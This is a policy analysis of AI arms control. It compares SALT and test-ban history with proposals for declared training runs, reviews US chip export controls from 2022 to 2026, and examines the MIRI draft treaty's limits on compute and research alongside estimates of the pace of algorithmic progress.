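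The narrower bargain, without a third limit on MIRVs, may have been the only one available. William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the talks, but he doubted that Nixon could have forced both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on defences past the Pentagon and then persuaded Moscow to agree. The MIRV case still shows that the easiest limit to check is not always the best one to adopt first. The launcher freeze would have been just as easy to verify in 1975, but a ban on MIRV tests would have been harder.

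### Declared training runs

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has compared his plan for slowing AI development with SALT. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, draws more cautious lessons from arms control in his article for War on the Rocks. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Any undeclared or unmonitored run above a set amount of computation would be illegal, but the agreement would not limit the size of declared runs or the capability of the resulting models.

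AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint technical body would compare some of those records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask for access to a site if the records did not match. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a capability cap because its main benefit is warning. It could be easier to reach, because neither country would have to stop developing AI or trust that the other had stopped.

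That depends on both governments preferring warning to surprise. Daley thinks they might if each expects the race to continue and neither believes a small lead would give it lasting dominance. A leader that thinks it is close to a decisive advantage has little reason to share warning of its progress, though a country that is behind would be more willing to do so.

Daley's proposed agreement would keep the monitoring and give up the cap, the reverse of the 1963 compromise, in which the test-ban negotiators kept a prohibition and gave up inspections. This avoids the argument over how much AI development to allow, but the two sides would still have to settle how much access to give each other, the problem that prevented a comprehensive test ban. The agreement would therefore be easier to reach than a monitored cap, but not necessarily easier than an agreement that needs no access.

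To check that a training run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and used, and what the training involves. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading company trains its models. Missile silos were easier to monitor because they were distinctive and visible from above, whereas a data centre may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies at the same time.

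Better technology does not necessarily solve this, because software that detects a hidden training run can also extract secrets from compliance records, including records collected years earlier. Daley describes a loop in which a country that fears spying provides less data, which leaves more uncertainty about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then demand closer monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. He proposes designing the monitoring system to prove compliance without exposing much else, and to let the inspected country check what the monitor collected. Researchers have reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

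Declarations would also miss some progress, because developers can make a model more capable without a new training run by giving it more computation when it answers a question. And monitors might discover an illegal run too late, after someone has copied the finished model. Chip inventories and trusted records would still be useful for a later cap, so declared runs could be a first step towards one. But the history of test bans gives little reason to expect the next step to follow quickly.

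### The objection that AI cannot be counted like missiles

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, reject the whole comparison. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping the total, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. In their view, countries compete over chips, factories, talent and electricity, and arms control was never designed for that. (They disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section containing this argument, which they edited.)

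They also expect China to cheat while American courts enforce the rules at home, and they think any slowdown would help the country that is behind. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access.

The objection is persuasive against a treaty capping "AI" as a whole or banning all its military uses. CNAS (2022), an American security think tank, also considers a ban on all military uses probably infeasible, but thinks governments could prohibit or regulate particular ones. The objection is less persuasive against an agreement on large training runs, because inspectors can look for the chips and electricity such a run needs without deciding whether the model is a weapon.

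Dodge and Hochberg call chips and manufacturing tools real chokepoints, even though existing controls leak, and propose strict controls on hardware and remote access to it. Enforcing those controls would require knowing where many of the chips are and who uses them. The same information would help check a treaty, although a treaty would also require China to admit monitors or share records.

SALT counted launchers because satellites could see them, but launchers were only a proxy for what mattered most, destructive power. Governments were able to agree on this proxy, but the MIRV build-up shows how badly it can fail. The five-year launcher freeze did not provide for regular revision to keep up with such changes. In AI, the efficiency gains that erode a compute cap could play a similar role.

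The charge of cheating is harder to answer. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Ronald Reagan abandoned the limits of SALT II, the successor agreement, in 1986 and accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the permitted number of missiles and bombers and of encrypting data from missile tests. Monitoring can help find violations, but it cannot make a government want to comply. Daley accepts this and describes his comparison with arms control as methodological rather than strategic. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that neither could escape retaliation. A country that believes AI could give it a permanent lead may see no similar reason for restraint.

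## United States chip export controls: a limit on training hardware alone

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to deny China advanced chips through a changing set of controls, an approach that Dodge and Hochberg prefer to a treaty. The controls are the closest thing so far to a real test of limiting one input to AI, although the United States imposed the limit on a rival and did not accept one itself. They restrict the hardware that Chinese developers can buy, but leave them free to do research, gather data and release whatever models they build. Four years of evidence show where those developers directed their effort.

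### The chips designed around the rules

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to send certain chips to China. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, would normally refuse one. The rule covered only chips that reached both of two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The second threshold was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

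The controls included the second measure because a large training run splits a model across thousands of chips, which constantly pass partial results to one another. If the links between chips are slow, the chips spend time waiting for data.

Since a chip had to reach both thresholds, a manufacturer could escape the rule by missing either. Nvidia's A100 reached both, so the company sold China the A800, which did the same arithmetic over slower links. It then made the H800 from the newer H100 in the same way. Nvidia's published specifications give these figures:

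| Chip | Processing performance | Chip-to-chip rate, GB/s | Memory rate, TB/s | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Free | Restricted |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Free | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Free | Free |

The rule barred Chinese companies from buying the A100, but for about a year they could legally buy a chip with three times its processing performance.

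In October 2023 the bureau concluded that chips the rule did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did. It dropped the chip-to-chip rate, so a score of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a data-centre chip (National Law Review, 2023). It also added a measure of performance density to stop buyers from combining many small chips that each stayed under the threshold (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

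Performance density is the processing score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The new rule restricted any data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Suppose a company replaces one data-centre chip that scores 4,800 with three that score 1,600 each. The smaller chips pass the first test, but if each measures 200 square millimetres, its density is 8 and the new rule restricts it. Exporters had to notify the bureau before shipping a middle tier of chips to China. That tier began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

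Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9. That score was just over 1% below the middle tier's threshold, much as navies after 1922 built cruisers right up to the 10,000-ton limit.

The H20 had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but a faster memory, which suited it to inference. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip must read the model's weights from memory. If a model takes up 40 gigabytes, an H20 can read it 100 times a second and an H100 about 84 times. The H100's extra arithmetic helps when it answers many users at once or reads a long prompt, but for a single stream of text much of it sits idle. A chip that is good at inference can also contribute to training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a very large number of attempts. (Proposals for inference-only chips would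 have to deal with the same overlap.)

Companies in the industry had asked for longer notice of new rules. The bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components.

### Efficiency, borrowed outputs and other routes

The best-known response to the controls was more efficient training. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model in 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, or about eight weeks on its cluster of 2,048 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Meta had reported 30.8 million H100 chip-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, so V3 needed about an eleventh as much chip time.

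Part of the saving came from methods that would help on any hardware. The model used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each piece of text, and much of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers. Other methods dealt with the H800's slow links. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, and they limited how many machines the model could send each piece of text to.

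V3 is weaker evidence against chip controls than many people thought in early 2025. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which had the full arithmetic speed of the H100 and which Chinese companies could legally buy until late 2023. V3 shows that good engineers could work around the H800's reduced bandwidth, but not how they would have managed if the first rule had covered that chip.

Developers can also save computation by *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter controls, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the resulting models improved. But if distillation works well, a developer benefits from computation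 another company paid for, and a limit on chips doesn't prevent this.

Renting computing capacity was even simpler. The bureau had advised cloud companies that providing it was not an export, because no chip, software or technology passed to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). By October 2023 the bureau was citing credible reports that Chinese companies used data centres abroad, and it asked cloud providers what rules would help. It closed the gap in November 2026, more than three years later.

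The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the new rule, which covers data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company headquartered in China access to a combined processing score of more than 12 million. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can also apply to the data centre's owner after the chips have arrived. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that companies already providing such access have 90 days to get a licence, and that the rule extends to training models on a Chinese customer's behalf. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need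 licences too, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

Twelve million is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With that many chips, a company could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months without a licence. The rule counts data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads, so it seems a company could still make smaller rentals at several unconnected sites. The rule may also face a legal challenge. The bureau had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it doubted it could act without one.

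There is no good public count of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is several times what Nvidia was earning from licensed sales to China itself. The forecast is an indirect guide to how much computing power is rented, and Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips instead.

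Estimates of smuggling are even rougher. In 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That is small compared with China's total stock of several million, but smugglers have no reason to carry weakened versions such as the H20. If all 140,000 had been H100s, their combined arithmetic speed would have matched that of more than 900,000 H20s.

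The slowest route is for China to make its own chips. Nobody outside China knows how many it makes. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) report in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that, for 2025, the Trump administration estimated Huawei could produce 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 800,000. They also find that Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, then China's best chip. They expect the gap to widen because Huawei forecasts slower improvement than Nvidia does.

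### Chips, computing power and models in late 2026

By 2026 the United States had partly reversed the policy. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. The United States still did not allow sales of Blackwell chips, the next generation.

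Few H200s reached mainland China. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first deliveries that Beijing approved, to ByteDance and Tencent, arrived in August. Each company could buy up to about 100,000 H200s under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

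In November Nvidia disclosed that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, and that it had since stopped shipping them. It did not say why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If the $2.4 billion covered all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for only $4,000, far below the price of an H200, so either Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other quarters or the estimate of 600,000 is wrong.

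For much of 2026, China's import policy limited H200 deliveries more than American licensing did. Beijing wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology. Chinese companies were keener to buy the chips and had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by April.

Estimates of China's total computing power depend on how one counts. CSIS, a Washington think tank, projected in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that by the end of 2025 China would have 4.6 million AI chips and the United States 14.3 million. About 2.7 million of the Chinese total were American chips modified for the Chinese market, such as the A800, H800 and H20. If the projection is roughly right, well over half of China's stock consisted of chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the American limits. (It assumed deliveries that later rules may have prevented, and it left out smuggled chips and foreign cloud services.)

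A count of chips understates the American lead because the American chips are better. Phillips-Robins and Tan weight the chips by performance and put the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in April 2026 at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. On that estimate, China has about 8% to 10% of the combined total.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. In January 2026 Epoch AI compared the dates on which each country's models first reached the same level on its index of many benchmarks. Since 2023 the Chinese models, most of them with openly published weights, had reached each level an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The comparison covers only released models, so it may understate the lag if American companies keep stronger ones for internal use. It also predates the H200 deliveries.

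### Whether scarcity taught efficiency

The controls may have backfired by leading Chinese engineers, who could not buy the best chips, to develop more efficient methods and a domestic chip industry. DeepSeek's work on communication between chips is good evidence for part of this, because it compensated for a weakness that the American rule had created. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, writing in The Washington Times (2026), calls chip denial a speed bump. He argues that China's main constraints are now electricity, data centres and the ability to run large systems, and that its companies are wary of American chips because Washington can cut off the supply again.

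The other reading is that the efficiency gains would have come without the controls. American developers had plenty of chips and also made training cheaper, since a company that halves the cost of a run can afford a larger one. Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that the cost of V3 roughly fit the existing downward trend, though he runs a competitor and favours the controls. Peter Barnett's study of algorithmic innovation suggests that much of this research needs little computation. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

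The evidence on the pace of improvement better supports the second reading. Nobody can observe how DeepSeek would have worked with unlimited H100s, but training became more efficient in both the United States and China, and only China faced controls. The controls seem to have affected which problems Chinese engineers worked on more than how fast they solved them.

The orders for two million H200s count against Hsu's view that chips are no longer the main constraint, since companies do not usually order hardware they have no use for. His point about reliability explains Beijing's reluctance better than the companies'.

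A tenfold gap in computing power leaves a gap of only seven months between models. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips and equally good methods would run a year behind. The shorter lag would mean that the follower is making up some of the difference through distillation, copying published methods or putting a larger share of its chips into one project.

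CSIS stresses the last of these. It expected China to be able to assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips, as large as those used for the biggest American training runs at the time, while remaining far behind in total. It doubted that China could keep matching the biggest runs if a leading model came to need millions of chips. In that case the controls would restrict China more over time, even if they looked weak in the first years. Chips also last for several years, so Chinese companies continue to train models on chips they bought before a rule changed.

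None of this shows how much of the seven months is due to the controls, since American companies also had more money and an earlier start.

### Denial compared with an agreed limit

The United States did not limit its own training. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, described the aim in 2022 as keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. A policy with that aim can succeed even while American and Chinese models both grow more powerful, as they did.

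Publishing more efficient training methods is a much more serious problem for an agreed safety limit than for export controls. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too. If a method makes training twice as efficient for everyone, the American lead in computing power gives the same advantage as before, but a fixed cap on training compute becomes weaker because developers can train more capable models under it.

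Some of the other routes would matter less under an agreement. China had no reason to help enforce a rule directed against it. Smuggling broke American law, but China had not promised to prevent it. Renting computing power abroad was legal for years. Parties to a treaty would at least have promised to police their own companies, and could open their data centres to one another. Cheating would still be possible, but a government that wanted the agreement to last would have reason to look for it.

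Export controls are much faster to introduce than a limit two governments must agree on, because one government can write the rules and revise them when a company finds a gap. The 2023 revision took only a year. But that government can also easily relax them. The United States decided to allow H200 sales after months of lobbying by Nvidia, which would have found it harder to loosen a limit that two governments had signed.

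John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants the United States to approve chip exports to China only while total American AI computing power is at least ten times China's. Sales would stop if the ratio fell below ten and resume if it recovered. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest a ratio of eight or nine, and would allow only chips that match what China can make in quantity. They concede that the ratio is hard to measure. When estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four, an error could lead officials to stop or approve a year's worth of orders. Such a trigger depends only on the two countries' relative computing power, so it would never require either to slow down.

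Export controls may also make a later agreement harder to enforce, because each year they remain in force gives China more reason to build chip factories whose output foreigners cannot count. The history of the H200 suggests that American chips have also lost some of their value as a bargaining tool. By late 2026, the US government was offering chips that the Chinese government would not let Chinese companies collect from Hong Kong.

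## The MIRI draft treaty: training compute and research restricted together

American export controls restricted China's supply of chips but left Chinese developers free to look for better training methods. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, would restrict both chips and research into training methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published its fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They believe nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, so the treaty would delay its development until somebody does, possibly for decades.

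The United States and China would each have a veto on the treaty's executive council. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections, maintain the detailed rules and test models. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to sign.

### What the treaty would limit

The rules for training depend on how much computation a run uses.

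| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, mainly for models older than the treaty | Ban |

The 10^24 FLOP limit is slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect models below the limit to be safe with current methods, and they wanted some margin for better methods later. They call their numbers guesses that need further study.

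By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the limit and published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from running those copies, so the 10^23 limit is meant to stop developers from greatly improving them. As drafted, it applies to each run separately, so a developer could apparently carry out several smaller runs on the same model unless a later annex said how to add them up.

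Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission because models trained with so little compute have seemed harmless so far. Hobbyists are also unlikely to exceed that limit by accident, since sixteen H100 chips need about a week to reach it. For a larger run, a developer would have to submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and an unlisted method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

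The chip rules are mainly meant to let inspectors check compliance with the training rules. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty doesn't restrict smaller groups of chips. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, but operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not determine. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site. The council could cap yearly production to prevent any country from building a stockpile that would let it advance quickly after withdrawing.

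The deadline for small clusters is unclear. The treaty's text gives governments 120 days to move every cluster of more than sixteen H100s to a declared site, but the accompanying timetable allows two years to register clusters of fewer than 100.

The research rules would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across many scattered sites, and better AI chips or ways to make them. The technical body would sort such work into a controlled class, which governments would have to monitor, and a prohibited class, which nobody could fund, teach, publish or host. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

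Some of these rules keep the inspectors' methods effective. More efficient chips draw less power for the same work, so a secret data centre full of them would be harder to spot. Training spread across small sites could escape a rule based on cluster size.

Scher and colleagues would rather stop too early than too late. They argue that once a model can cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new models, which would require more invasive monitoring. They thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to need such controls. The treaty lets existing models keep running, and this permission becomes harder to defend the longer governments wait.

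The paper also describes one way governments might reach such a treaty, as an illustration and not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and efforts to track chips, then notify each other of large training runs. They would negotiate the limits on training, chips and research only after these steps, and as a single package.

### Why the limit is on compute

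Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. They propose limiting training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

The treaty still uses capability tests. The technical body could pause an approved run if monitoring showed worrying abilities. It would also test models trained below the limit to learn how much ability a given amount of computation now produces, and could revise the thresholds in response. In urgent cases its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. The need for both countries' agreement could become a serious weakness if training methods kept improving, because the threshold would have to fall repeatedly.

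### How fast a compute cap erodes

Suppose training methods become *g* times as efficient every year. After *t* years, a run of 10^24 FLOP is worth 10^24 × *g*^*t* in the starting year's terms. It matches a 10^26 run from the starting year when *g*^*t* = 100, so

*t* = ln(100) / ln(*g*).

| Yearly gain in efficiency (*g*) | Years until a 10^24 run matches a 10^26 run | FLOP needed after three years to match a 10^24 run |
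|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10^21 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

The same arithmetic applies to small clusters. By the time a 10^24 FLOP run can match an earlier 10^26 FLOP run, matching an earlier 10^24 FLOP run will take only 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which the treaty would leave unmonitored, can perform that computation in a week. Even at *g* = 3, this hundredfold reduction would take only 4.2 years.

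Delay has a similar effect. If the treaty took effect two years after the 10^24 FLOP limit was set, and training efficiency tripled each year, developers could stay within the limit and train models that would originally have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The treaty paper uses the threefold rate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell by about a factor of three each year between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece that compares the published estimates, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 for that figure.

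*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common capability scale, gives the sixfold rate as its main result. Another method in the paper gave a median of about 10, with individual results from 2 to 400, but the researchers considered it quite unreliable.

The highest rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by Aaron Scher, the treaty's first-named author. For a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he tracked the least training compute that any model had used to reach each score, and measured how quickly it fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average was a factor of 57 a year, and the median was 16.

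The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000, and each depended on a handful of models. One reader suspected that two unusually inefficient models had inflated the average. When Scher left them out, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. He expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Scher's post measures how little compute later developers need to match an ability that someone has already demonstrated. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match a stronger model but does not necessarily help a developer surpass it. Under a 10^24 FLOP cap, distillation would help developers match any 10^26 FLOP models that existed when the treaty began. Once they had done so, they would have no stronger model to copy, and progress would presumably slow.

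All these rates may be too high for a world with a cap, because researchers measured them while training runs were growing quickly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 could have come from the switch from an older design to the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help large runs more than small ones. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Under a cap, developers could no longer get such gains by training larger models.

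Epoch AI converts these results into a 2.23-fold yearly gain at 10^23 FLOP, which would lengthen the 4.2 years in the table to 5.7. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so that figure extrapolates the trend by a factor of 100,000. The opinion piece also attributes much of the measured progress to better data, which a ban on new algorithms might not cover. The treaty's definition of training methods does, however, include selecting and generating data. The opinion piece's best guess is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

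Later summaries still give different rates of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists three sources that put the rate at 3 to 4.

The disagreement matters most for a short pause. After one year, a 10^24 FLOP run would be equivalent to 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the lowest rate in the table and 6 × 10^25 FLOP at the highest. At the lowest rate, a government that wanted only a year or two for safety work might manage with a compute cap alone. Over decades, the choice of rate hardly matters. A 10^24 FLOP run would take at least twenty years to match a 10^26 FLOP run only if efficiency grew by about 26% a year or less, and all the central estimates are far higher.

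Average rates also don't show sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Another discovery of that size could leave governments little time to lower the threshold. A method outside deep learning might need so little computation that it would fall below any threshold. Scher and colleagues give both possibilities as reasons to restrict research from the start.

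### How much computation a discovery needs

If researchers could find better methods only by running enormous experiments, a compute cap would slow research by itself, and a separate research ban would add little. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests that premise against past discoveries. Peter Barnett works at MIRI and later co-wrote the treaty, so his study is not independent support for it.

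He listed 36 pretraining innovations behind two openly published models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it and estimated the total computation used in the paper's experiments and the combined speed of the chips that ran them, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s).

| Innovation | Purpose | Total FLOP | Hardware speed, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
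| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into short pieces | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | Basic design of current language models | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Spreads training efficiently over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

ZeRO needed a lot of hardware, but its inventors could test it without training a whole model, so it needed very little computation. A quarter of the 36 innovations used negligible computation.

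Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under different caps. About half could still have been developed if each project had been limited to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The result was also about half when each project was limited to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow research dramatically.

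The treaty's compute limits are looser than either of these. It would leave groups of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, which is twice the hardware in Barnett's example, and its thresholds apply to single training runs, not to a project's total compute. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100s would need about 42 minutes to perform as many operations as all the experiments in the transformer paper.

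The study may understate how much computation research needs. It leaves out failed experiments, earlier work that each paper built on, and later tests at a larger scale. It also omits innovations that companies kept secret, and all of post-training. But researchers under a cap would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner, so some discoveries that used more computation than the cap allows would still have happened.

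Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the amount used has also been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow research noticeably. But researchers chose these amounts when computation was plentiful, and they may have used much more than they needed.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research resources between staff and computation from 2014 to 2024, as computation became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between the two. An elasticity of 2 means that if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation, a company uses about 2% more computation per researcher. An elasticity near zero means the company needs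 the two in nearly fixed proportions, whatever they cost.

The basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that researchers could replace computation fairly easily. An alternative model assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so experiments become more expensive as those models grow. Its elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra researchers cannot make up for missing experiments.

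Suppose that staff and computation have equal weight in research, and a government cuts research computation by 90% while staff numbers stay the same. Research effort would fall to 46% of its old level if the elasticity of substitution between staff and computation is 2.58, and to 10% if it is zero.

The data are too weak to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. They had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second result could be badly wrong if that share has changed over time.

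Even if the second model is right, a cap on the size of training runs would not necessarily slow research. In that model, the number of experiments is research computation divided by the computation in a frontier training run. If the largest permitted run shrank from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP and research computation stayed the same, a company could run a hundred times as many full-size experiments. To slow research by restricting chips, governments would have to limit the total computation available for experiments. The treaty's approval rules would restrict experiments above 10^22 FLOP, but not smaller ones.

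*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu's work on a possible shortage of compute for experiments. The paper models only how far AI systems can replace human researchers, and leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues call research restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. The restrictions they propose would cover teaching and publishing as well as experiments, which raises a free-speech problem in the United States. Their main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works,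 but dropped the case as moot.

They cite other American precedents, including export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996 and secrecy orders on patent applications. They claim only that these precedents show similar rules are feasible, not that such rules work. AI is also a harder case than nuclear weapons were in 1946, because private companies already hold much of the knowledge that the treaty would restrict.

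Tracking researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development is more dangerous, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, international control and transparency to limit abuse. Their reply is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence may arrive fairly soon. Anyone who doubts this would compare the treaty's surveillance with ordinary life rather than with that danger, and find it much harder to justify.

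Enforcement would depend more on people than on machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments could grant asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

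This might work for the large teams that build frontier models today, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical training. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice, and Barnett's results suggest that such a group could discover something important. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey the law, especially if governments start by cutting off funding and publication.

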